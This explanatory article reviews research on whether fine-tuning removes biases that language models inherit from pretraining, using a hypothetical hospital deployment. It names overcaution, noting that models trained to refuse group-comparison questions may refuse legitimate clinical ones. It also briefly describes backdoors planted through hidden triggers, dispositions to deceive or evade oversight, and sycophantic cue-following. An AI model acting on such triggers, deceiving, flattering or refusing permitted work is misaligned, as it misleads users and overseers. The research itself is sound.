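# How well fine-tuning corrects a base model's biases, and what risk remains when its training data is unknown

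## Base models, fine-tuning and the kinds of bias a model can inherit

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, selects one, adds it and repeats the process. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Very few organisations can afford to train all those weights from scratch, so most take a model that someone else has trained and train it further on their own examples. This further training, on a dataset far smaller than the original one, is called fine-tuning.

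Organisations usually fine-tune a model for a particular task, such as answering customers or summarising case notes, but they often also hope that good examples will remove the base model's bad tendencies. An inherited bias is a systematic tendency that a fine-tuned model has because its base model had it. "Bias" here covers any such tendency the organisation did not choose, from sexist word associations to silence about a massacre. A correction is a reduction in an inherited bias caused by fine-tuning. How well corrections work is disputed. Controlled experiments have produced evidence both for and against the bias transfer hypothesis, the view that a model's early biases carry over into whatever people build on it.

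### How developers make a language model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer collects a very large corpus, mostly web pages along with code, books and scientific papers, and trains the network to predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to make the actual next token more probable, which lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) across the corpus. Developers filter the text for quality, but the training objective does not distinguish true or fair sentences from false or unfair ones. The model therefore learns regularities in how people write about women, foreigners or governments in the same way it learns grammar and chemistry.

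A base model predicts text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best-documented case of how much data training involves. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage of its training in *Olmo 3* and released the data for each. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Larger models use several times as much. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 33 trillion tokens for the bigger one.

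Midtraining is a short last part of base-model training on higher-quality or specialised data. For Olmo 3 it consisted of 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, after which the developers added 50 to 100 billion tokens of long documents. Practice varies. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that Apple's model had 6.3 trillion tokens of pretraining, then another trillion in which the developers cut back low-quality web text. Midtraining can also include the kinds of data used in later stages. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into their midtraining data, and the survey reports that the developers of Yi-Lightning did something similar in its final phase. A tendency that researchers find in a "base model" therefore need not come from raw web text.

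Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually starts with instruction tuning (or supervised fine-tuning), in which the developer trains the model to predict good answers to example requests. The version of Olmo 3 for ordinary conversation was trained this way on 2,152,112 prompts, of which about 110,000 (roughly 5%) came from safety datasets.

The next stage, preference training, uses judgements of which of two answers is better. Ettinger and colleagues used 259,922 prompts for this stage, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both against a frozen copy of the model to limit how far the weights change. The model learns much from the contrast between the two answers. An early version of the team's reasoning model had an average benchmark score of 70.3. Training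 it only to imitate the preferred answers lowered the score to 64.5, whereas training it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised the score to 72.9. A finding that "post-training" did or did not remove a bias is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of post-training the researchers used. Many developers add a last stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and a program or another model scores them.

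*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists the training token counts for two open models. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 had 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion of midtraining and 37.5 billion of post-training. The smaller Olmo 3 model had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining (including long documents) and 45 billion of post-training. For both models, post-training used less than 1% as many tokens as the earlier stages combined.

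### Cheaper ways to adapt and run a model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of added weights. In a layer that multiplies its input by a large matrix W, LoRA replaces W with W + (α/r)·AB, where A and B are thin matrices, r is their narrow dimension and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

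Despite the saving, LoRA performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning on the task itself. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that LoRA recovered a median 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found the two similar in most post-training settings, though *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites results in which the gap widens on code and mathematics. None of these comparisons measured whether LoRA removes biases equally well. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that instruction tuning with LoRA leaves a model's output closer to that of the pretrained model than full fine-tuning does. This closeness preserves useful knowledge, but it might also preserve unwanted tendencies.

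Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model costs less to run. At four bits, the precision DeepSeek chose for much of its V4 models, each stored number can take at most sixteen values before scaling.

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, so the student can inherit biases from the teacher as well as from its own base model. DeepSeek uses distillation to merge several specialist models into one. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older answers in their instruction data with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and many of the preferred answers in their preference data came from Qwen3, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Neither teacher's training data is public, so a model may pick up tendencies from undisclosed data even if its developer publishes every document in its own corpus.

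### Weights without data

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, usually without the training data. An open-data model also comes with its training data, which researchers need to trace a model's tendencies to the text behind them. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes the way models use what they represent internally, compared six base models with their post-trained versions. The study could follow the change stage by stage only in the three models from the Olmo and Apertus families, whose developers had published intermediate copies. Those families also have known training data.

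Most people who fine-tune do not work with models of that sort. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open models and found that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 69% of new fine-tunes and other adaptations by February 2026. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements about pretraining, taken from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies' openness. Qwen releases met between three and five requirements, and successive DeepSeek releases fell from six to three. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19, against 16.07 for the 14 releases that came with substantial access to code and data. Islam and Zaman note that part of this gap exists because access to data and code helped to define the groups. No open-weight release gave an adequate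 breakdown of its corpus by domain, and only two did so by language. Disclosure rules, where they exist, generally require a summary of the data, not the data itself.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main place where developers share open models. It also describes a growing layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models, so the file an organisation downloads may already be several steps removed from the original developer.

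A developer's post-training can be hard to avoid. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba did not release a base version of its 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Anyone who builds on that model starts from Alibaba's post-training as well as its pretraining, and may have trouble telling which of the two produced a given tendency.

### Five things that studies call bias

A hospital might download an open-weight model whose developer has not disclosed the training data, and fine-tune it on 20,000 clinical questions and answers curated by its own doctors. At 500 tokens per pair, the set would contain 10 million tokens. DeepSeek's larger V4 model saw 3.3 million times as many in pretraining. The ratio suggests that the doctors' examples would directly cover only a small part of the model's behaviour. It does not settle which training has more influence, because fine-tuning comes last and concentrates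 on the format in which staff will use the model.

The most familiar bias the hospital could have inherited is a social stereotype, an association between a group of people and a trait or role. Hugging Face's *Bias and limitations*, a page of an online course, demonstrates this with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. BERT's top suggestions for a sentence about a man's work were lawyer, carpenter, doctor, waiter and mechanic, while for a woman they were nurse, waitress, teacher, maid and prostitute. BERT's developers had trained it on Wikipedia and a collection of books, so knowing the data and choosing respectable sources did not prevent the problem. The course also warns that fine-tuning will not make such bias disappear, but the demonstration can't support that warning because it includes no fine-tuned model. In the hospital, a stereotype might show up as less attention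 to chest pain when the patient is a woman.

Models can also make errors of judgement that resemble human cognitive biases and need not involve any social group. The standard example is the framing effect, in which a model recommends an operation when the prompt gives a 90% survival rate but advises against it when the prompt gives a 10% death rate. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes such errors mainly to pretraining and much less to instruction tuning.

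Political slant and censorship affect what a model favours, omits or refuses to discuss. Both can matter in a hospital, for example when a patient asks about abortion or a public health officer asks how a government handled an epidemic. Political slant and social stereotypes do not always occur together, even among models tested in the same study. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tested political leaning through news summaries and found the models largely neutral, with a slight lean in some. On questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, all four models' answers were slightly closer to women's than to men's.

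A disposition is a readiness to act in a certain way, such as to deceive the user, flatter, or evade oversight. The concern is the model's conduct across many situations more than its treatment of any one topic. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) attributes some of this conduct to what the pretraining corpus contains about AI, so that writing about treacherous machines helps to produce them. Its experiments included a post-training stage with 2.1 million instruction examples, about a hundred times the hospital's set, and 150,000 preference pairs.

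The last kind of bias is a backdoor, which is behaviour the model shows only when its input contains a hidden trigger. For example, someone might publish web pages that teach a model to recommend a particular drug whenever a certain product code appears in a referral letter. Without the code, the model's answers would look ordinary.

Researchers call all five kinds "bias", but a result about one may not hold for another, partly because their causes differ. A stereotype probably comes from millions of scattered sentences, while a trigger could depend on a small number of planted documents. Censorship may come as much from a developer's post-training as from the corpus.

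The fine-tuning data also covers some biases more than others. The doctors' examples will mention men and women on nearly every page, so training has many chances to change how the model treats them, but it has little chance to change the response to the product code if no example contains it. The biases need different corrections as well. To correct framing effects, the hospital wants the model to give the same answer to two wordings of the same facts. It cannot simply ask for identical answers for men and women, because some diseases present differently in women. Correcting censorship may require the model to supply facts that it has learned to leave out or never learned.

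Measurement may be the largest obstacle. An average over a few hundred ordinary prompts can reveal a stereotype quite well, but it will almost always miss a hidden trigger, because ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain it. It may also miss a readiness to deceive unless the test gives the model something to gain by deceiving. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* reports that errors of judgement persist through instruction tuning, but this is evidence only about that kind of bias. The paper suggests using its method to study other behaviours in future work.

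### Did fine-tuning fix it?

Suppose the hospital's testers write 500 pairs of case descriptions that differ only in the patient's sex, for medical conditions where sex should make no difference. They find that the untuned model recommends urgent referral more often for the men, and that fine-tuning almost closes the gap. Saying that fine-tuning "fixed the problem" can then mean three things.

It can mean that the bias decreased on the tested task. The 500 pairs test this directly, provided the doctors kept them out of the training data and the model has not just become more cautious with everyone.

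Correcting a bias can also mean that the correction extends to cases outside the fine-tuning data. The correction's reach is how far it extends to new topics, languages and tasks. The 20,000 examples are questions and answers, perhaps all in English. The staff may soon use the model to draft discharge letters or to talk with patients in Polish, and the 500 pairs contain neither.

Finally, it can mean that the correction will last. Durability is how well a correction survives later changes to the model, such as more training or compression. The hospital's engineers might quantize the model to fit it on a cheaper server, and a year later they might train it again on appointment letters. That training would be benign fine-tuning, which uses ordinary data that contains nothing harmful, and nobody would think to repeat the sex-difference test afterwards.

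A correction could remove a bias completely on the test but fail in Polish, or work in every language until the engineers compress the model. Residual risk is the chance of harm from inherited tendencies that remain after correction and testing. For the hospital, this risk comes from the bias its testers found but only partly removed, and from any tendencies they had no reason to look for. Without the training data, they have few clues about where to look.

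## When curated fine-tuning data overrides an inherited bias

The bias transfer hypothesis is that biases from pretraining carry over into fine-tuned models. If it is true, changing a pretrained model's biases should also change those of the fine-tuned model. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the hypothesis and tested this prediction in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They also considered the claim that the pretrained model determines most of the harm a fine-tuned model does. If so, an organisation could achieve little by curating its own data.

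Most of the evidence that fine-tuning data can override an inherited bias, including their results, comes from classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list. The main studies date from 2022 to 2024, and the earliest used models that are tiny by current standards. Classifiers are probably the easiest models to correct, because their fine-tuning data contains examples of every answer they can give. A chat model writes open-ended text, much of it about things its fine-tuning data doesn't cover.

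### Changing the model and the data separately

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on two tasks. The first was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography. The dataset had more than 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations, with pronouns removed, though words such as "mother" could still reveal gender. The second task was to decide whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic, using a dataset of just under 130,000 comments.

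To measure social stereotypes before fine-tuning, the team compared how strongly RoBERTa associated "he" and "she" with each occupation, and measured how negatively it completed sentences about groups such as gay people or Muslims. To measure them afterwards, they looked at the classifiers' errors. For each occupation, they divided the share of she/her biographies that the classifier got right by the same share for he/him biographies. For the comments, they checked how often the classifier flagged harmless ones that mentioned a particular group.

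They then altered the pretrained model. In some runs they replaced its weights with random numbers, which amounts to skipping pretraining, and in others they added noise to its word vectors. For the biographies they also tried a debiasing method that replaces each vector h with h − γΣ⟨h, vⱼ⟩vⱼ, where the vⱼ are directions associated with gender and γ sets the strength. These changes greatly affected the bias before fine-tuning but had very little effect on the bias after it. Across occupations, the errors of the model without pretraining had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the ordinary model. The errors after debiasing at fifty times the standard strength had a correlation of 0.96 with those after no debiasing. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a he/him biography as from a she/her one, however strongly the team debiased it.

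Pretraining mattered somewhat more for the comments. Skipping it reduced the median bias a little, but the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay", did not shrink. Skipping pretraining also cut accuracy from 94.3% to 67.4%, so the comparison is with a rather poor classifier.

A regression suggested that the fine-tuning data was the main influence. When the share of she/her biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of correct answers was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%. For the comments, the corresponding figures were 6.3% for a 10% rise in toxic mentions of a group and 3.7% for a large rise in the pretrained model's negativity towards it.

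Steed and colleagues tried to reduce bias by changing the fine-tuning data. When they balanced the he/him and she/her biographies within each occupation, the pattern of errors hardly changed (its correlation with the original was 0.94). They also deleted every comment that mentioned one of the identity terms. After this, the correlation with the original pattern of bias was 0.93 in the pretrained model, compared with 0.09 in a model without pretraining. The pretrained model labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic.

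The bias against identity terms seems to have had two sources, pretraining and the fine-tuning data, and either was enough to produce it. A model without pretraining learned it from even a few mentions in the fine-tuning data, while a pretrained model kept it when the data had no mentions. Deletion is also a weak kind of curation, because removing every comment about gay people removes the harmless ones along with the toxic ones and leaves nothing to contradict what the model has already learned.

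Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this design with BERT and got similar results for rebalancing and for deleting identity terms. They then used BERT's numerical representations of words to find the 75 words in the biographies closest to "he" and "she", and removed them. This reduced the pretrained model's bias in every occupation. The paper's title overstates its evidence, since deleting terms from the comments still helped only without pretraining. If the test biographies also lacked the 75 words, as the description suggests, the researchers had hidden gender from the classifier without teaching it to ignore gender. An organisation would then have to remove the same words from every document it processed.

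### A deliberately gendered image model

Researchers can deliberately build a bias into a pretrained image classifier. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, trained a network from scratch only to distinguish men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They also trained three control networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each network to detect 11 other attributes, using 1,024 images per attribute and updating every layer. They measured spurious correlation with gender as the difference between how often the classifier wrongly reported an attribute in women and in men.

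For seven of the 11 attributes, the gendered network ended up no more biased than the most biased control. For the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags) it was more biased.

Two properties of an attribute helped predict which group it fell into. One was its correlation with gender in the fine-tuning data, measured as the share of women among the images that show the attribute. When nearly all the people with earrings are women, a network that already recognises women can do well without learning much about earrings. The other was salience, meaning how easily a network learns the attribute compared with gender. A network is more likely to use gender as a substitute for a slightly open mouth, which is harder to spot, than for eyeglasses. Both effects were statistically significant, but the estimates rest on 22 observations and have wide margins of error.

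The amount of fine-tuning data also mattered. Wang and Russakovsky varied it from 16 to about 130,000 images to find when the gendered network became no more biased than a control. This took about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags, which are less salient and more correlated with gender. These thresholds are rough, since earrings still counted as an affected attribute at 1,024 images in the first comparison. Skipping pretraining gave a fairer classifier, but with little data it was also much less accurate.

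Few organisations can collect enough data to make the problem disappear, so the researchers also tried changing the makeup of the data. In their eyebag task, women initially made up 20% of the people with eyebags in both the training and test images. The researchers then changed that percentage in the training images only. The table gives results for MoCo, a widely used pretrained network. AUC measures accuracy, with 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. The gap is the difference in false positive rates between women and men, and zero is ideal.

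| Women among training images with eyebags | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighted images | Gap, reweighted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Moving from 20% to 30% cut the gap by about two fifths with no loss of accuracy. At 40% the gap almost vanished, with a small loss of accuracy. Giving more weight to existing images, which requires no new data, achieved roughly 60% to 70% of the same reduction. With only 128 training images, the researchers had to change the percentages more to get an effect.

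These numbers are the most encouraging in this literature, but they don't measure inherited bias alone. The original fine-tuning images were also skewed, so some of the improvement came from removing a bias that fine-tuning had been adding. Another experiment in the paper better separates inherited bias from bias learned in fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky compared networks that had seen only one variety of a category in pretraining, such as blond hair but not brown within "light hair", with networks that had seen the missing variety. They then raised the missing variety's share of the fine-tuning examples from 10% to 30%. With 128 images, this made up for the missing pretraining in six of 12 cases. With 1,024 images, it did so in eight but still fell short in the other four.

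### When clean data leaves the bias in place

A year earlier, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) had reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and trained a network on the result. This gave the network a backdoor, with the square as its hidden trigger. They then fine-tuned the network on other image tasks whose training data contained no yellow squares, but adding the square to a test image still made the network misclassify it.

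The researchers use a simple linear classifier to explain why clean data can fail. Let w be the classifier's weights. Training on an example x with label y changes w by −η(σ(w·x) − y)x, where η is the step size and σ(w·x) is the predicted probability. Every change is therefore a multiple of a training example. If a feature v is at right angles to every example (v·x = 0), no step can change w·v, the classifier's sensitivity to that feature. Such features always exist when there are fewer examples than input dimensions. Large networks are not linear, but the result probably carries over in part, so training data that never contains a feature does little to change how the model responds to it. The hospital's doctors would face this problem with a trigger they had never heard of.

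Wang and Russakovsky suggest a different reason for the disagreement. In many of their experiments, Salman and colleagues froze the network and retrained only its last layer, which leaves most of the biased features unchanged. They also ran versions in which every layer could change, so the earlier paper has enough results to test this explanation.

The explanation fits the results for the yellow square. Training every layer weakened the trigger even when the new data contained no squares, and the trigger had even less effect on most of the other network designs the team tried. The team also put squares on the new training images at random, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This eliminated the trigger when every layer was free to change, but not when layers were frozen.

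Curated fine-tuning data works less well against biases that involve ordinary features. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on data in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 new faces, with 2,500 in each combination of age and sex. The network remained more sensitive to gender than one that had started from balanced data, even when fine-tuning could change every layer. A small sample can't be the reason, since 10,000 is more than twice what the eyebag classifier needed.

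The difficulty of the task may explain the difference. Wang and Russakovsky had left "young" out of their attributes because it looks different in men and women, and had kept attributes that look much the same in both. A network can learn to detect earrings without using sex, but to classify age it has to rely on facial signs that differ between men and women. In the age experiment, the network was also fine-tuned on the same task it had already learned, so it started with a biased answer that was partly right. Neither paper tests these explanations, but they matter for the hospital because its model can't simply leave sex out, which makes its task more like classifying age than detecting earrings.

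### Fairness after LoRA

Many organisations fine-tune with LoRA, which also freezes the original weights. Unlike retraining the last layer, LoRA adds trainable matrices throughout the network, so it can change how the model processes its input at many points. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to correct a bias.

Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B to stop them completing sentences about gender and sexuality with insults and stereotypes. The training data consisted of harmless completions of prompts that had produced harmful ones. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful output. LoRA left much of it, especially at low ranks (the rank is the narrow dimension of the added matrices). The LoRA models' predictions moved further from the original model's as the rank increased, but none moved as far as those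 of the fully fine-tuned model.

However, the low-rank models in this experiment may have learned too little in general, because LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning and Das and colleagues report only one learning rate for this task. They also generally trained each model once, for a single pass through the data. Their results on classifying movie reviews vary by model. When one group was much smaller than the other in the training data, GPT-2 had an accuracy gap between groups of 11.5 percentage points on one dataset after rank-2 LoRA, compared with 2.1 after full fine-tuning. For the larger OPT model, the gaps were 3.8 after rank-2 LoRA and 3.4 after full fine-tuning.

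In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) made sure that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in task performance before comparing the fairness of the two methods. Across hate speech detection, face classification, translation and text completion, they found that LoRA was not consistently less fair, and that its rank had little effect on fairness. In one case LoRA was less fair with a small image model, but the difference disappeared with a stronger one.

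Ding and colleagues wanted to know whether LoRA makes a model less fair as a side effect, so they mostly chose tasks that do not teach fairness. Das and colleagues were trying to remove a bias and asked whether LoRA removes as much of it as full fine-tuning. Only the translation experiment in Ding's paper comes close to that second question. Turkish has no gendered pronouns, so a model translating from it into English must choose whether an engineer is "he" or "she". After training on balanced translations, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B used both pronouns about equally, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Training on stereotyped translations produced stereotyped models under both methods, although Llama-2 picked up less of the stereotype with LoRA. LoRA can apparently learn a correction that is part of the task, provided it learns the task properly.

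Ding and colleagues also found a measurement problem that affects any such comparison. They asked fine-tuned models yes-or-no questions about the likely gender of a reviewer. The fully fine-tuned Llama-2 answered "Yes" more than 99% of the time, while the LoRA version preferred "No" 99% of the time. Reversing the meaning of the question did not change this. The models were favouring a word, so a tester who asked the question only one way could have reported that they had opposite gender biases.

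### Generative models and data that targets the bias

More recent work on generative models suggests that ordinary instruction tuning reduces bias less than the classifier studies might lead one to hope. In *Bias after Prompting*, a study from Apple, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B. They gave the models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male. The average size of this bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 percentage points in Mistral, and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. On sentences where the pronoun could refer to either person, Falcon's bias rose slightly.

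The team also reports that the biases before and after instruction tuning had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98, and concludes that instruction tuning does not substantially change a model's biases. The correlations are weaker support for this than they look, because they don't measure the size of the biases. If fine-tuning halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. In another experiment in the same paper, adding 100 carefully chosen counter-stereotypical examples to the prompt reduced the average bias of Llama 3 8B from 27.8 to 15.1 points, yet the correlation with the original biases stayed at 0.9 or above. The modest falls in bias in Mistral and Falcon are better evidence that instruction tuning changed little.

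This study has the advantage of using the same measure of bias before and after fine-tuning. Earlier researchers, including Steed and colleagues, used different measures before and after, so a weak link between their results could partly reflect mismatched tests. But unlike cross-tuning experiments, which can give different base models the same data, this study cannot separate the effect of the base model from that of the instruction data. The developers of Mistral and Falcon also did not design their instruction data to target this bias.

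Fine-tuning corrects a bias much better when the data targets it directly. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) started with 385 questions that invite a prejudiced answer, such as whether men or women are lazier. They reworded each in six ways, for instance by swapping the order of the groups or calling the question hypothetical. Including the originals, this gave 2,695 questions, which they paired with short answers such as "I can't answer that." They added 2,695 factual questions with normal answers to preserve the models' general abilities.

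They fine-tuned three small models that had already been through instruction tuning or distillation, then tested them on a separate set of 385 questions with the same kinds of rewording. Unbiased answers rose from 54.7% to 88.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 76.0% to 88.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 54.9% to 87.6% for a distilled DeepSeek model. Accuracy on factual questions changed by less than two points. But the correction was uneven, and the larger Llama model still gave biased answers to 39% of questions about age. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training, made both Llama models worse.

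So a few thousand examples can change how a modern generative model responds to a known bias. It is less clear what the models learned, because the test questions came from the same three templates as the training questions. The scoring also counted a refusal as unbiased and, for questions beginning with "why", any explanation as biased. A model could therefore score well by learning to refuse a type of question, even if the bias remained. That bias might still affect a job reference or a triage note, where nobody asks the model to compare two groups. Salimian and colleagues also tested the models straight after fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the correction would survive further training.

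Refusals can also do harm. A doctor might reasonably ask why older patients fall more often than younger ones, or why women with heart attacks wait longer for treatment. Both questions closely resemble the ones these models learned to refuse. The factual questions in the test could not reveal this problem because the researchers deliberately chose ones that do not compare social groups.

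## What pretraining still determines after instruction tuning

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version, as the Apple study does, cannot separate the influence of pretraining from that of the instruction data. Researchers can separate the two by tuning several base models on the same data, or by varying a base model's pretraining data and then tuning every version in the same way. Experiments of both kinds have found that pretraining has a lasting influence. Its strength depends on the type of bias and on whether the later training data addresses that bias directly.

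### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* uses a method it calls cross-tuning, which trains two base models on both their own instruction dataset and the other's. The models were OLMo-7B (a predecessor of Olmo 3), whose existing tuned version used Tulu-2, and Google's T5-11B, whose tuned version used Flan. The experiment repeated each combination with three random seeds, which vary the order of the examples and the starting values of the new weights, producing 12 tuned models.

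The team tested for 32 cognitive biases, mostly with questions about decisions at work. To test for anchoring, which is over-reliance on the first number mentioned, the team asked the model what percentage of some equipment to allocate to a new procedure. In a second version, they first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the answers to the two versions, scaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model shifts in the same direction as people usually do, and a score near zero means no systematic shift.

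A model's 32 scores make up its bias vector, so models with similar patterns of bias have vectors that are close together. The researchers grouped the models by base model, by instruction data and at random, and compared the groupings using a silhouette score. A model's silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other models in its group and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. The score for a grouping is the average silhouette over all models. A score near 1 means the two groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

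Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. Only the first was statistically significant. Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, while models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer. A finer analysis scored most of the biases separately in each of 200 scenarios. There, instruction data also had a significant influence, but it was again smaller than that of the base model (0.034 against 0.066).

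The framing effect depended mostly on the pretrained model. OLMo's average score was 0.52 after training on Tulu-2 and 0.47 after Flan, while T5's scores were 0.13 and 0.11. Other biases depended more on the instruction data. OLMo's score for the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one already owns, was −0.55 after Tulu-2 but −0.15 after Flan.

### How much weight the scores can bear

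A silhouette score of 0.104 is low, partly because of random variation. Three runs of training T5 on Flan gave scores of −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias (favouring members of one's own group). Such noise spreads the models apart, which lowers the silhouette score of any grouping. The base model could therefore have a real influence despite the low score, but knowing the base model would not help much in predicting a particular bias in a particular tuned model.

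The training method may have weakened the influence of the instruction data. To save computing time, the researchers used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models gained at least 85% as much as the originals on a test of general knowledge, but their biases were much smaller. Google's own Flan-T5 scored 0.90 for in-group bias and 0.86 for status quo bias, whereas the LoRA versions averaged 0.19 for both. Heavier training on Flan seems to have produced the larger biases, so the instruction data might have mattered more in a full-scale cross-tuning experiment.

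The experiment also compared only two base models and two datasets. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in their pretraining text, and the grouping by base model reflects all of these differences. If the base models had been similar and the datasets very different, the results might have grouped by dataset instead.

A replication answers some of these objections. The researchers tested six models that other teams had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which have similar architectures, by full fine-tuning on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. However, there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even if grouping by base model scored highest of the ten, that would happen by chance one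 time in ten.

Cross-tuning is moderately good evidence that a base model's pattern of judgement errors stays partly recognisable after tuning on general-purpose instruction data. It provides little evidence about how well deliberate correction works, because neither dataset was designed to reduce these errors. It provides even less about social stereotypes, because one of the 32 tests was for stereotyping and the average scores for all four combinations were between −0.06 and 0.02, too close to zero to show any pattern.

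### Biases that appear during tuning

Cross-tuning mainly compares tuned models with one another. Two years earlier, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared tuned models with their own base models and found that tuning seemed to create biases. One was the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a risky one that is worth more on average. Mistral 7B's score for this effect rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after instruction tuning. GPT-3 scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned successor scored 0.24, and one that OpenAI had also trained with human feedback scored 0.67. Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, also rose, with T5's score for invalid arguments going from 0.03 to 0.39. The paper left open whether these biases came from pretraining or from the tuning data.

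More recent evidence concerns cue-following, in which an irrelevant hint changes a model's answer. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of cue on multiple-choice questions. In one, the user remarks that the answer is probably C. In others, the prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier turn in which the model has already chosen C. Among questions that a model answered correctly without the cue, the researchers counted how often it switched to the wrong answer the cue favoured.

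In OLMo 2, the rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after instruction tuning. The team tested each stage of post-training only in this family, but found similar results when comparing base and final models in three others. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times in the whole test, and the tuned version about 5,950 times.

Qwen2.5 7B was the exception. Among questions on which a model either followed the cue or kept its correct answer, the base model followed the cue 54% of the time and the tuned model 24%. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. They could not test whether this caused the difference. If it did, Qwen's base model had already learned indirectly from the post-training of those earlier models.

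Preference training can also introduce a bias. According to *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct's preference for harmless options stayed flat from the base model through instruction tuning, then jumped during preference training with DPO. A sister model built for reasoning went through the same stages without acquiring the preference. The Instruct model's preference pairs ranked answers to users, while the reasoning model's pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, so the content of the data probably mattered more than the training method.

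### Latent tendencies

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* suggests how pretraining could be the main source of a bias that appears only after tuning. It distinguishes a latent bias inside the base model from the observed bias in its answers. In this account, pretraining sets the latent bias, and tuning affects how much of it appears.

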